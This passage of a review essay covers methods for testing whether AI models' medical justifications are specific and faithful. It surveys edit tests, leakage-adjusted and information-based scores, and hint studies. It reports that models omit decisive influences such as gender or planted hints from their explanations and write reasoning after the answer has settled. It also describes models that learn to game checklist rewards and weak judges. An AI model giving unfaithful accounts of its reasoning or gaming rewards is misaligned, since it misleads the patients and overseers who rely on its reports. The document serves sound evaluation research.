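An evaluator can also edit the research that a model receives. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) started with 203 questions about whether a treatment had raised, lowered or made no difference to some outcome, each accompanied by reports of the relevant randomised trials. They then replaced the treatment's name throughout the question and reports with a made-up word, an unrelated medical treatment, an everyday object or a toxic substance. This produced 809 altered items, in which trials might appear to show, for example, that a bowling ball or mustard gas had benefits.

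Nine models mostly gave the same answers when a substitute replaced the real treatment. They could also answer "uncertain", and did so more often for the substitutes when they had no trial reports to read. With the reports, the substitution raised the average rate of "uncertain" answers by less than 13 percentage points in every model, even when the models were prompted to be sceptical.

It isn't obvious that the answers should have changed. A question that begins "Given these studies" is about what the trials found, and the numbers were the same. A made-up word could be the name of a new drug, so keeping the same answer is reasonable in that case. Mo and colleagues accept that models should usually follow the evidence they receive, and say it is unclear when they shouldn't. But a careful reader would at least object to a trial of mustard gas, so the reasons should change even if the answer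 doesn't.

Mo and colleagues therefore also examined the models' written reasoning, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 to judge whether it recognised that the treatment was implausible. The judge was right on 90% of the 70 examples that people checked. With trial reports in the prompt, explicit objections largely disappeared, and up to 80% of the responses about toxic substances showed no awareness of a problem. Some models instead reinterpreted the substitute, including one that suggested "SIM card" might mean a flat and "possibly absorbable" material.

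In another response, a model planned to compare the uptake of HIV treatment in two groups by calculating "ladder% − standard%". The edit had changed the text of its reasoning, but only by replacing the name of the treatment with "ladder". This would count as a response to the edit if we compared the wording, but not if we compared the argument.

### Letting models choose the edit

In both of those studies, the researchers decided what to change. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) asked the models to decide. They gave six models 150 questions from American medical licensing exams. After a model answered, the researchers chose a different answer option as the target. The model had to make the smallest realistic change to the case that would make the target correct, and then answer the edited question.

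In one successful edit, MedGemma 27B, a medical model from Google, changed a man's weight from 50 kg to 100 kg, which doubled the correct dose of the anticoagulant heparin from 1,500 to 3,000 units. In a failed edit, GPT-4o mini changed the sex of a patient with inflamed bowels from male to female. The change was realistic but had no bearing on the diagnosis, and the model's answer stayed the same.

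Only 228 of the 900 edited cases (25.3%) were valid. The 672 failures were of four kinds:

| Failure | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| the edit did not change the answer | 385 | 57.3% |
| the edit changed too much of the case | 175 | 26.0% |
| the model restated the target answer instead of changing a fact | 104 | 15.5% |
| software could not read the response | 8 | 1.2% |

Answering the questions accurately did not guarantee valid edits. MedGemma answered 87.1% of the original questions correctly and produced valid edits for 63.3%. A version of DeepSeek R1 answered 81.6% correctly, but only 10.0% of its edits were valid.

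An edit may leave the answer unchanged for at least two reasons. The model may have chosen a fact that wasn't decisive, as in the bowel case, or it may have chosen a decisive fact and then failed to respond to it. The total of 385 doesn't separate these. The target was the first option that differed from the model's answer, so some targets may have been impossible to reach with a small edit. For the man with inflamed bowels, the target finding would probably have required a different disease and different scan results. Language models judged whether the edits were realistic, and no clinicians checked their judgments.

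The validity rate measures only decisions, because it depends on whether the second answer matched the target. It still shows that evaluators shouldn't rely on the tested model to choose decisive facts. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) similarly reports that most of the minimal edits models proposed to change their own predictions failed to do so.

In a second experiment, Purkayastha and colleagues did examine the explanations. They added a sentence giving the patient's race and sex to each question and compared the results with those for the unaltered question. The answer changed in 20.3% of 5,400 comparisons. They measured how much the explanations changed as 1 minus the average cosine similarity of their embeddings, and the models' scores ranged from 0.169 to 0.462. However, embeddings can change with the wording as well as the reasons, and the researchers compared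 neither result with a noise floor. Given what Yang and colleagues found, much of the 20.3% could be the models' ordinary sensitivity to any change in the prompt.

### Scoring the decision and the reasons together

*MedGuideX* (Shen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a full edit test. It used 100 cases based on medical guidelines, with two edited versions of each. Both edits changed a finding, but only one should change the recommended action. The models received the relevant guideline and answered each version in a separate query.

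Two judge models then scored the written reasons. A response got credit only if it identified the decisive facts, applied the right rule and any exception to it, and reached the correct action. The table compares Qwen3.5-9B, a small general model, with MedGuideX, a version of it that the researchers had trained on guidelines:

| Result | Qwen3.5-9B | MedGuideX |
|---|---|---|
| correct before and after an edit that should not change the action | 47% | 59% |
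| correct before and after an edit that should change the action | 35% | 51% |
| correct action, all versions | 58.7% | 68.3% |
| correct action with adequate reasons, all versions | 50–52% | 59–60% |

Both models did worse when the action had to change, as we would expect if they sometimes rely on the general pattern of a case. Depending on the judge, 7% to 9% of responses recommended the correct action without adequate reasons, and a test that scored only the decisions would have counted these as full successes.

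The judges scored each response separately, so the study doesn't report how often the reasons changed between versions. GPT-6.1 Sol wrote the cases, edited them, supplied the reference answers and served as one of the two judges. Any mistake it made about a guideline could have affected both the questions and the scores, though the other judge gave similar results.

Jang, Chu and colleagues (2026) compared the reasons directly in *TRIAGE*. They trained a model to estimate the risk of death or sepsis in hospital patients and to write a rationale for each possible outcome. They then randomly picked half the sentences in a rationale, erased the measurements those sentences relied on, and ran the model again. A judge that didn't know which sentences they had picked rated how completely each original sentence had disappeared from the new rationale, from 1 (still there) to 5 (gone). Sentences that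 had lost their evidence averaged 4.63, compared with 1.86 for the rest.

The 1.86 acts as a control because it measures how much the rationale changed where the evidence was still available. The gap is large, so the rationales followed the patient's data. But erasing a measurement is an easier test than changing it. A model that only listed the available measurements would also stop mentioning potassium once the potassium result was gone. A more informative test would change the result from dangerously high to normal and check whether the argument changed accordingly.

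### Objections to the edit test

Editing a case can make it contradict itself. The sentence Purkayastha and colleagues added sometimes conflicted with the rest of the question. For example, a 45-year-old white man "presents with a 25-year-old woman". If the answer changes after an edit like that, the model may be reacting to the contradiction. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) raises a similar concern about tests that insert random words into a text.

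Evaluators can avoid most of these contradictions by also changing everything that follows from the fact. If they delete the second man's haemorrhage, they should also delete the brain scan that showed it and his appointment with the neurologist. This alters more text, so the irrelevant edit has to be longer too. Clinicians can then check the edited cases. In *MedEinst*, four physicians reviewed 1,500 pairs for plausibility, minimal editing and other qualities, and 96.1% passed.

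Software can do some of this checking with less effort. *Position, Not Provenance* accepts an edit only if it changes exactly one clinical detail and alters enough of the text to be more than a trivial rewording. But the same model makes the edit and reports how many details changed, so mistakes could go undetected.

Experts may also disagree about which facts are decisive. Some doctors would let the second man restart an anticoagulant in week six, while others would refuse because of the bleeding seen in the ENRICH-AF trial. If an evaluator moved his haemorrhage from three weeks ago to six, these doctors would disagree about the correct decision but might still agree that the date matters. If they do, the evaluator can expect the reasons to change without requiring a particular decision.

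It helps to ask several experts independently, before anyone has seen the model's answers, and to report the facts they agree on separately from those they dispute. But the agreed facts are probably the easier ones. A model could respond well to a haemorrhage that every doctor would notice and still handle a borderline blood pressure reading badly.

The third objection is that a model can be right to keep its decision. Suppose the evaluator deletes high blood pressure from the first man's history, which weakens the argument for an anticoagulant but doesn't eliminate it. A model could still sensibly advise the drug, but it should no longer give a stroke score of 2 as the reason. An evaluator who counted only changed decisions would wrongly record this as a failure to respond to the change.

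This is why the first step asks for the expected decision and the expected reasons separately. The evaluator should also look for cases in which either of two facts would justify the decision on its own. A 55-year-old man with atrial fibrillation, no other stroke risk factors and a haemorrhage three weeks ago has two good reasons to avoid an anticoagulant. If the evaluator deletes the haemorrhage, the advice should stay the same and rest on his low stroke risk alone. The advice should change to "start" only if the evaluator also gives him the first man's age and blood pressure.

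## Does a specific justification show what drove the decision?

A justification can pass an edit test and still be wrong about what produced the decision. Researchers first worked on justifications that add nothing to the decision, which is a simpler fault.

### Reasons that restate the verdict

"He should wait, because it is too early to start" looks like a reason but only repeats the decision. Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) received many explanations like this when they paid online workers to explain the labels in a dataset of 570,000 sentence pairs for *e-SNLI*. Each label shows whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. For the pair "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" and "An adult is walking away, empty-handed", a worker connected the two contradictory sentences by pointing out that holding a stick uses the hands. Other workers just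 copied both sentences into a template, such as "[first sentence] implies [second sentence]".

The researchers listed the templates they had noticed, 56 according to *Teach Me to Explain* (2021), and flagged any explanation fewer than ten edits from one of them. This flagged 11% of the dataset, and workers wrote new explanations for those pairs. They also graded 1,000 explanations by hand and reported a final error rate of 9.6% overall and 19.6% for pairs in which the first sentence implied the second.

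Most of the remaining explanations still follow a formula. *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations* (2019) lists common ones, such as "X is a type of Y". An explanation in this form can be informative, though, because "a spaniel is a type of dog" gives the reader a fact that connects two sentences.

Camburu and colleagues also point out that one explanation can support opposite labels. "A woman is a person" explains both why "A woman is in the park" implies "A person is in the park" and why it contradicts "There is no person in the park". A reader who has both sentences can work out the label from the explanation, so it isn't empty. But a reader who has the second man's whole file can't work out a decision from "anticoagulation should be weighed against bleeding risk". An evaluator should therefore read a justification together with its case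 before calling it generic.

### Leakage-adjusted simulatability

Simulatability is how well an observer can predict a model's output. A good justification should help an observer who has read the case predict the decision, but a justification that states the decision would help too. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) call this leakage and propose a score, LAS, intended to control for it.

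The observer, usually another language model, predicts each decision from the case alone, from the justification alone, and from both together. A justification leaks if the observer can predict the decision from it alone. The score averages the gain in each group, then averages the two groups so that the larger one doesn't dominate:

gain = correct with case and justification − correct with case alone

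LAS = (average gain if leaking + average gain if not leaking) ÷ 2

In symbols, with x for the case, e for the justification and ŷ for the model's decision:

LAS = ½ (G₁ + G₀), where Gₖ is the average of 1[ŷ | x, e] − 1[ŷ | x] in group k

Each bracketed term is 1 if the observer predicts the decision correctly and 0 otherwise. Group 1 contains the leaking justifications and group 0 the others.

Suppose ten justifications contain only "he should start" or "he should wait". The observer correctly predicts nine of the ten decisions from the cases alone and all ten when also given the justifications, a gain of 0.1. Another ten justifications don't leak the decision and don't improve the observer's predictions, so their gain is 0. LAS is the average of the two gains, (0.1 + 0) ÷ 2 = 0.05.

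That score is near zero only because the cases were easy. If the observer had predicted just four of the first ten decisions from the cases alone, the same empty justifications would have gained 0.6, and LAS would have been 0.3. The adjustment limits how much the leaking group counts, but it doesn't remove the benefit of stating the answer.

Leakage isn't always a fault. Hase and colleagues estimate that people's explanations leaked about 85% of the time for everyday multiple-choice questions and 97% of the time in e-SNLI. Those explanations still had LAS scores of 14.7 and 4.3 percentage points, compared with 10.3 and 6.7 for the best model's explanations.

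Online workers also rated the explanations, and their ratings had little relation to LAS. The best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation alone revealed the answer. Readers who rate justifications may therefore reward a clearly stated decision more than a useful reason.

### REV

Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, compare each justification with a deliberately empty one, made by joining the question and the answer into a statement. For the question "Where can personal mushrooms be kept fresh?" and the answer "refrigerator", the empty version is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." One trained model predicts the answer from the empty version alone, and a second predicts it from the empty version plus the justification:

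REV = log-probability of the answer with the justification − log-probability without it

In symbols, with y for the answer, r for the justification and b for the empty version:

REV = log p(y | r, b) − log p(y | b)

Suppose the first model gives "refrigerator" a probability of 0.50. If the justification is "Mushrooms stay fresh in a refrigerator", the second model might give 0.51, and REV would be ln 0.51 − ln 0.50, or about 0.02. If the justification is "Cold slows the growth of mould", the probability might rise to 0.80, for a REV of 0.47. A negative score would mean the justification made the answer less likely.

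REV is also near zero for e-SNLI, at 0.08 for people's explanations and below 0.01 for models'. On three other datasets, people's explanations scored between 0.24 and 1.39. The REV paper attributes the low e-SNLI scores to the dataset's templates, but the empty version may be part of the reason. An empty version such as "A dog running in the surf indicates a dog is at the beach" already reveals the label, so even an excellent explanation has little to add.

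*RORA* raises this objection to REV in general, and proposes a score of its own that trains the predicting model to ignore words that give the answer away. It compares the scores on yes-or-no questions, including one about whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse:

| Justification | LAS | REV | RORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| relevant facts ("People can ride horses", and so on) | 0.024 | −0.038 | 0.115 |
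| relevant facts, then "The answer is True" | undefined | 0.145 | 0.119 |
| question and answer joined into a statement | 0.131 | −0.005 | 0.043 |
| "The answer is True" | undefined | 0.147 | 0.038 |

The metrics use different scales, so only the order within each column matters. REV ranked the bare answer first and the relevant facts last. LAS was undefined when every justification leaked the answer, because the non-leaking group was empty and the formula divided by zero. Only RORA ranked both sets of relevant facts above both empty versions.

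These scores reward any information that helps predict the answer, wherever it comes from, so they don't measure specificity. "Anticoagulants make bleeding more likely" adds medical knowledge to the second man's file, so it could score well even though it is true of every patient. The scores also don't measure correctness. Two older models, GPT-3 and LaMDA, had similar average REV scores for their reasoning (0.92 and 0.99), although GPT-3 answered 77% of the questions correctly and LaMDA only 59%.

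### Predicting the answer to a related case

Readers can also judge a justification by what it implies about other cases. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) call this counterfactual simulatability. A reader sees the model's answer and explanation, then tries to predict the model's answers to related questions.

In one example, GPT-4 said it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect it to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but GPT-4 said it wasn't. The explanation was sensible, but it misled the reader about how GPT-4 would answer a related question.

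The main measure counts only the related cases for which the explanation implies an answer:

precision = correct predictions ÷ cases in which the reader can make a prediction

For yes-or-no questions, precision ranged from 77% to 84%, compared with about 50% for guessing. GPT-4's explanations were somewhat more precise than GPT-3.5's. Explanations written before the answer were no more precise overall than those written afterwards, which is surprising if the earlier text guides the answer. Precision also had almost no correlation (0.02 or less) with how plausible readers found the explanations.

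A reader can predict little from a generic justification. Suppose an evaluator writes ten variations on the second man's case, changing details such as the date of his haemorrhage or the condition of his heart valves. "Clot risk and bleeding risk must be balanced" doesn't imply a decision in any of them, so precision is 0 ÷ 0, which is undefined. A reader given "wait, because he bled three weeks ago and has no valve disease that would justify the drug this early" might predict the decision in eight of the ten variations. If six of those eight predictions were right, precision would be 75%.

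A justification that allows only one prediction has perfect precision if that prediction is correct, so an evaluator should also report how many cases the reader could predict. Even when models wrote yes-or-no questions to suit each explanation, readers could make a prediction for only about 59% of the questions.

The researchers also measure generality, which is 1 minus the average similarity between the cases a reader can predict. The aspirin rule is general in this sense, but not generic, because it lets a reader predict the advice for many different patients.

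### What changed the answer, and what the model mentioned

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that models can't faithfully explain their own output. When a user asks why a model gave an answer, the model generates an explanation the same way it generated the answer, without access to a record of the computation behind that answer. This is a good reason not to treat the explanation as a first-hand report of how the model reached its answer. But the facts the model cites could still have affected its answer, and researchers can test this by editing those facts and checking whether the answer changes.

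Turpin and colleagues (2023) ran an influential early test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They asked models questions about two people that invited a social stereotype, and added weak evidence that the models could cite as an excuse for a stereotyped answer. The models' explanations could hide the stereotype's influence.

In a similar example from *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 which of two candidates was better qualified to be a nurse, a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman. It chose the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When they swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it chose the older candidate, now a woman, 70% of the time. It cited age, traits and skills in its explanations, but never gender.

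Their method repeats this comparison for every fact that another model can identify in a question. They calculate two numbers for each fact:

effect = how far the model's answers shift when the fact changes

mention rate = share of explanations that imply the fact mattered

A fact's effect is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σ p′ ln(p′ ÷ p), averaged over the edits, where p is the share of runs that gave each answer before an edit and p′ is the share afterwards. A fact that made no difference would have an effect of 0. Applied directly to the nursing example, the formula gives 0.70 ln(0.70 ÷ 0.26) + 0.30 ln(0.30 ÷ 0.74), or about 0.42, for gender, although its mention rate was 0.

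Faithfulness is the correlation between the effects and the mention rates across all the facts in a question. A score of 1 means that the explanations mention facts in proportion to their effects. The researchers tested three models on 30 questions about social stereotypes and 30 from medical licensing exams, with 50 responses to each version of a question:

| Model | Stereotype questions | Medical questions |
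|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 | 0.30 |

The scores are too uncertain to rank the models. For example, GPT-4o's medical score could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.65. The models are also two or more years old, and *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024) found that faithfulness depends on the model, the task and the type of explanation.

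One medical question shows how an explanation can be specific but unfaithful. A 19-year-old woman with anorexia collapses at cheerleading practice, and the model has to choose her long-term treatment. These are the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

| Fact | Effect on the answer | Mention rate |
|---|---|---|
| her mental state on arrival | 0.32 | 0% |
| her refusal of further treatment | 0.10 | 96% |
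| her vital signs, such as blood pressure | 0.07 | 100% |

The explanations contain plenty of detail about this patient but leave out the fact with the largest effect. The size of the mismatch is uncertain, partly because the method can have trouble with related facts, and her mental state and refusal of treatment may well be related.

Generic explanations can be unfaithful too. Another question described a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale and asked which was incompetent. The models almost always answered that it was impossible to tell, and the two GPT models explained that the men's actions were ambiguous. But when the researchers removed the references to wealth, both GPT models frequently chose the man who had asked for help with measurements. The actions were still just as ambiguous, so ambiguity can't fully explain the original answer, even though that answer was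 sensible. Matton and colleagues suggest that safety training makes the models decline questions like this one that mention social identity.

### Hints that models don't mention

Researchers can also introduce an influence themselves. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) extended earlier work on influences that models don't mention to reasoning models, which reason at length in writing before they answer. Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, ran a broader test on 11 models in December 2025. Each multiple-choice question contained a hint that pointed to a wrong answer, such as "A user who is usually correct believes the answer is B."

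The models mentioned the hint in 20.7% of 1,908 trials. The rate was 2.0% for GPT-5.2 and 48.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Telling the models that someone was monitoring their reasoning made no clear difference (21.8%).

The other 79% of responses were not necessarily unfaithful, because the figure covers all trials, including those in which the hint didn't change the answer. A model that ignored the hint had no need to mention it as a cause. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) also argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. A better measure would cover only the trials in which the model chose the hinted answer and would not have chosen it without the hint.

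When Mehta asked the models afterwards whether they had noticed any hints, they answered yes in 99.4% of cases. Mehta interprets this as deliberate omission. But the follow-up question mentioned hints, and a model could look for one in the earlier conversation, so a yes is weak evidence that it had noticed the hint while writing its original answer.

Instructing the models to look for hints and report them raised the reporting rate to 100%, but they also appeared to report hints in 68.2% of control trials that had none. The instruction lowered accuracy by 15.9 percentage points and made the models more likely to follow the hints. Both reporting rates may be too high, because a program detected mentions by searching for words such as "hint" and "notice". If it treated the control trials the same way, it would have counted "I notice no hints" as a report. Even so, asking a model to disclose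 every influence could produce false disclosures, which would make its justifications look more candid without making them more faithful.

### Reasoning written after the answer has settled

The models in those studies could be tested from the outside. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied nine smaller models whose internal workings are open to researchers. At each step of the written reasoning, they estimated from the model's internal state how strongly it already favoured the correct answer, then checked whether the text had stated that answer yet.

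Across seven sets of reasoning problems, the internal estimate and the text agreed on 61.9% of steps. In 58.0% of the about 168,000 mismatches, the estimate hardly changed while the model kept writing what looked like deliberation. Much of this text seems to have been unnecessary. When the researchers replaced a sample of it with other text, accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points, a difference that chance could easily explain.

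The 61.9% measures timing, not whether the stated reasons were true. A doctor may recognise the right treatment at once and then write an accurate argument for it, which would fail this test because the answer came first. The method also tracks only the correct answer, so it is less informative when a model gives a wrong one. Still, the study weakens the assumption that a decision must follow from the reasoning written above it. A model could write a long, detailed deliberation about the second man's haemorrhage after it had in effect decided.

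### Specific or generic, faithful or unfaithful

Specificity and faithfulness can occur in any combination. In the table, the second man's file again mentions that the consultant dislikes anticoagulants:

| Type | Justification | What produced the decision |
|---|---|---|
| specific and faithful | "Wait, because he bled into his brain three weeks ago." | the haemorrhage |
| specific but unfaithful | "Wait, because he bled into his brain three weeks ago." | the consultant's remark, which would have been enough without the haemorrhage |
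| generic but faithful | "Anticoagulants can cause bleeding, so wait." | this rule, which the model applies to every patient |
| generic and unfaithful | "Clot risk and bleeding risk must be balanced, so wait." | the consultant's remark |

The first two justifications are identical, so any score based only on the text and the case must be the same for both. Both would pass a matching test, and an expert would approve of both. A high specificity score therefore can't show whether the cited fact or an unmentioned one produced the decision.

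The third justification is medically unsound, because the model would also tell the first man to wait when he should start the drug. But it accurately describes what the model did. Asking the model to be more specific could make things worse, because it might keep its rule but give the haemorrhage as the reason. The justification would then be specific but no longer faithful. The model's advice to the first man would be just as wrong, and the rule behind it would be harder to see.

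Two edits would separate the causes in the table, provided that the resulting changes exceed the noise floor. If the evaluator deletes the haemorrhage but keeps the remark, only the first model should switch to "start". If the evaluator then deletes the remark too, the second and fourth models should switch to "start", while the third would still output "wait". Deleting only the remark might not reveal the second model's reliance on it, because the haemorrhage could then lead that model to output "wait".

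This works only if the evaluator suspects that the consultant's remark may have influenced the decision. A list of medically decisive facts would leave the remark out, since a consultant's dislike of a drug shouldn't affect the decision. Matton and colleagues partly avoided this problem by editing every fact that a model could identify in each question, whether or not it ought to matter. This showed that references to social identity made models decline to answer, an influence that Turpin's earlier tests for stereotypes had not reported. But this approach can't detect an influence that isn't in the case description, such as a habit from training that affects every answer.

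## How can these measures be combined in one evaluation?

An evaluator can run all the tests on the same cases and interpret the results together, because a justification that passes one test may fail another. The design below is for a model that recommends a treatment and gives reasons. It uses 200 cases in 50 sets of four near matches, such as the four men with atrial fibrillation who differ only in their bleeding history and heart valves. The results in the worked examples are invented.

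### Building the sets

As in the edit test, experts choose the decisive facts and write down the decision and reasons they expect before anyone runs the model. The 50 sets should cover different treatment questions, because a model might handle anticoagulants well and antibiotics badly. At least two cases in each set should call for the same decision for different reasons, so that the decision alone doesn't identify the case.

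### The order of work

| Step | What the evaluator does | What a good result can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Mark permitted repetition | lists required headings, wording from the prompt and rules that apply to many patients | that a test penalises the model for text it had to repeat |
| 2. Collect outputs | runs each case five times, in a new conversation each time | that one unusual output misrepresents the model |
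| 3. Screen for repeated reasons | counts how often the same reason appears in cases that need different decisions | that the model uses a few stock reasons for everything |
| 4. Match within sets | asks a judge which of the four cases each justification belongs to | that the justifications fit all four near matches equally well |
| 5. Edit the cases | changes one decisive fact and, separately, one irrelevant fact, with five runs of each version | that the reasons ignore the decisive facts, or change with any edit |
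| 6. Check a sample | has experts read one justification from each set without seeing its scores | that false or unsound reasons are common |

Steps 3 to 5 compare reasons rather than wording, so the evaluator first reduces each justification to a list of its links between facts and conclusions. A mistake at this stage would affect all three steps, so the experts should also check some of these lists against the original text.

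Running three versions of 200 cases five times each produces 3,000 outputs. The evaluator can save some runs when a decisive edit turns one case in a set into another. For example, deleting the second man's haemorrhage produces the first man's case. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against reducing the noise floor by making the model's choice of words less random, because this changes the model's behaviour and can make the results vary more from question to question.

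The screen comes early because it needs no new runs. If the same three reasons appear in most sets, the evaluator may not need to pay for the other measures. The experts' time is the most expensive part, and even if they found no false statements in 50 justifications, the true rate could still be nearly 6%.

None of the steps can rule out an influence that the edits don't test, so an evaluator who suspects one, such as the consultant's remark, should add edits for it.

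### Recording where the text came from

Step 1 is easier if the software records where each part of a justification came from, as some systems do for medical notes. A template may supply the headings, a search system may insert passages from a guideline or the patient's record, and the model writes the rest. The log should label each passage as template, retrieved or generated, and identify the source template or document. It should also store the full prompt and the model's version and settings.

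These labels aren't enough by themselves, because the software would log a passage as generated even if the model had copied it word for word from its prompt. To find this copying, the evaluator can compare the generated text with the prompt and the retrieved passages, using the ten-word window from the studies of medical notes.

The screen for repeated reasons can then ignore template text, but it shouldn't automatically ignore retrieved text, because a sentence copied from a guideline may be the right reason for a particular patient.

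A log can also help locate a fault. If a justification doesn't mention the haemorrhage, the log shows whether the search system failed to find it or the model received it but left it out. Ekstrom proposes a similar staged audit for AI scribes, which checks speech recognition first, then whether the software attributed each statement to the right speaker, then what the note omitted. No published evaluation appears to have used provenance logs to detect generic justifications, although a limited search could have missed one.

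### Why the set is the unit of analysis

Suppose the judge in step 4 sees one justification from each case and matches 124 of 200 correctly, or 62%, where guessing would give 25%. If the cases were independent, the standard error, which measures how much the result would vary by chance, would be:

standard error = √(0.62 × 0.38 ÷ 200) = 3.4 percentage points

The cases aren't independent, because the four in a set share most of their text and serve as one another's wrong answers. If the judge can't tell two of them apart, both justifications are likely to be mismatched. A difficult treatment question can also lower the results for the whole set. The standard correction, given in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026), is the design effect:

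design effect = 1 + correlation within sets × (cases per set − 1)

With a correlation of 0.2, this is 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.6. The standard error grows by a factor of √1.6, from 3.4 to 4.3 points. The 200 cases therefore provide about as much information as 125 independent ones (200 ÷ 1.6). If the correlation were 1, they would provide as much as 50, one for each set.

The correction increases the margin of error from 6.7 to 8.5 points, but the judge's score of 62% is still far above the 25% expected from guessing. After adjusting for guessing, the judge recognised about 49% of the justifications, with a plausible range of 38% to 61%.

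Clustering matters more for small differences. Suppose a new prompt raises accuracy from 62% to 72%. If we treat the two results as separate samples of independent cases, the margin of error for the difference is 9.2 points, so the improvement looks real. With the design effect, the margin is 11.6 points, and chance could explain the improvement. Since both prompts used the same cases, it would be better to calculate the difference within each set and then average the 50 differences. Miller recommends paired comparisons like this, which usually reduce the margin of error because the same questions tend to be hard both times.

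The correction can be much larger in practice. In one reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that clustering made the standard error about three times as large. Reruns don't solve the problem, because five runs of each case produce 1,000 outputs but still only 50 sets. The evaluator should therefore average the runs of each case before calculating the error. Fifty sets is also about the minimum for this method. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of models' cultural values, puts the usual threshold at roughly 50 clusters, below which calculated standard errors tend to be too small.

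The evaluator should also check the accuracy of each set. An average of 62% could come from 25 sets with 99% accuracy and another 25 with 25%, which would mean the model gives specific reasons for some treatment questions and none for others. The correlation within sets would then be about 0.6.

### Reading the results together

| Repeated reasons across sets | Matching within sets | After decisive edits | After irrelevant edits | Likely reading |
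|---|---|---|---|---|
| few | well above chance | reasons change as experts expected | near the noise floor | The reasons are specific to the case. |
| many | near chance | reasons stay the same | near the noise floor | The model uses stock reasons. |
| few | near chance | reasons stay the same | near the noise floor | The reasons fit the treatment question but not the patient. |
| few | well above chance | cited facts change, conclusions don't | near the noise floor | The model adds details that do no work. |
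| many | well above chance | reasons change as experts expected | near the noise floor | The model applies a common rule where it holds. |
| few | well above chance | reasons change as experts expected | well above the noise floor | The model also reacts to details that shouldn't matter. |

The pattern in the third row is easy to miss because the screen would detect little repetition. For example, a model could write about clots and bleeding in one set and antibiotic resistance in another, yet each justification would suit all four patients in its set.

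The expert check applies to every row. In the first row, it separates sound reasons from specific but wrong ones. A matching result near chance counts against the model only if the judge can match experts' justifications to the right cases.

### Training against the score

Developers who know how an evaluation works may train or prompt a model to do well on it. If a prompt asks for three facts about the patient, the model will probably supply three, whether or not they affect the decision. This resembles overdocumentation in medical records.

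There is good evidence that training can have this kind of effect. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained a small model on medical questions, using another model to award points for each item on a checklist. Its score on checklists of this kind rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria written by physicians, which the training didn't use, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. A language model applied the physicians' criteria, so this isn't a clinical result. However, two judge models that weren't given any criteria also preferred the untrained model's medical answers.

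Before training, the researchers could see the problem by editing the model's answers and checking how the reward changed. Naming a checklist item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9.

Adding up the points caused part of the problem. When the researchers grouped the same items and gave credit only for answers that met every item in a group, the score on the physicians' criteria was 34.9 instead of 26.0. This was only a partial remedy, since the untrained model scored 54.1. Limiting the length of answers hardly helped. The evaluator of justifications should also avoid adding the six steps into one score, and count a case as a success only if its justification passes both the matching test and the edits.

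The judge can also be a weakness. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models with either a weak or a strong judge and had three more capable models check the points awarded. With the weak judge, the share of newly earned points in medicine that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. About a sixth of the wrongly awarded points went to answers that made the main claim but left out a required element such as the rationale. A judge used to test justifications needs to catch such omissions.

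Edit tests should be the hardest to pass by padding. A model that mentions every fact will fail the irrelevant edits, and one that inserts the changed fact into the same argument will fail the decisive edits, provided that the evaluator compares the new reasons with those the experts expected. A model can more easily do well on text-overlap measures by paraphrasing, and on a matching test by presenting case details as reasons.

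Two studies have trained models on tests of this kind, though their aim was faithfulness. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, inserted a word or a remark such as "My teacher believes the answer is A" into questions. They rewarded two small models for mentioning the insertion only when it had changed the answer. Half of the insertions had changed the answer, so a model that mentioned all of them would earn only half the reward.

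The correlation between influence and mention rose from near zero to between 0.40 and 0.66 on new questions with the same type of insertion. The explanations became shorter and didn't copy more of the question, so the models hadn't learned to pad. However, some of the gain may have come from changes in the models' decisions, because the researchers measured influence only on the original models. The skill also hardly transferred to other types of insertion. One model trained on inserted words reached a correlation of 0.18 on remarks, and the other showed no such transfer.

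Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, rewarded a model for reasoning that let a second model predict the first model's answer to a changed question. Prediction accuracy rose by 35 points when the change was a planted cue, such as a professor's opinion, but by only 2 points for more general changes. Training on cues that argued for an answer didn't improve accuracy on cues that argued against one. Models may therefore learn to handle the particular edits they train on. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) likewise found that training on one measure of faithfulness didn't consistently improve others.

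An evaluator should therefore keep some sets and some kinds of edit secret. It is better to write new sets for this than to hold back half of the 50, which would raise the standard error of the matching result from 4.3 to 6.1 points. The evaluator should also use a judge that developers didn't train against. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tracks the gap between the training judge's scores and those of a stronger judge from another model family, and treats a large gap as a sign of gaming.

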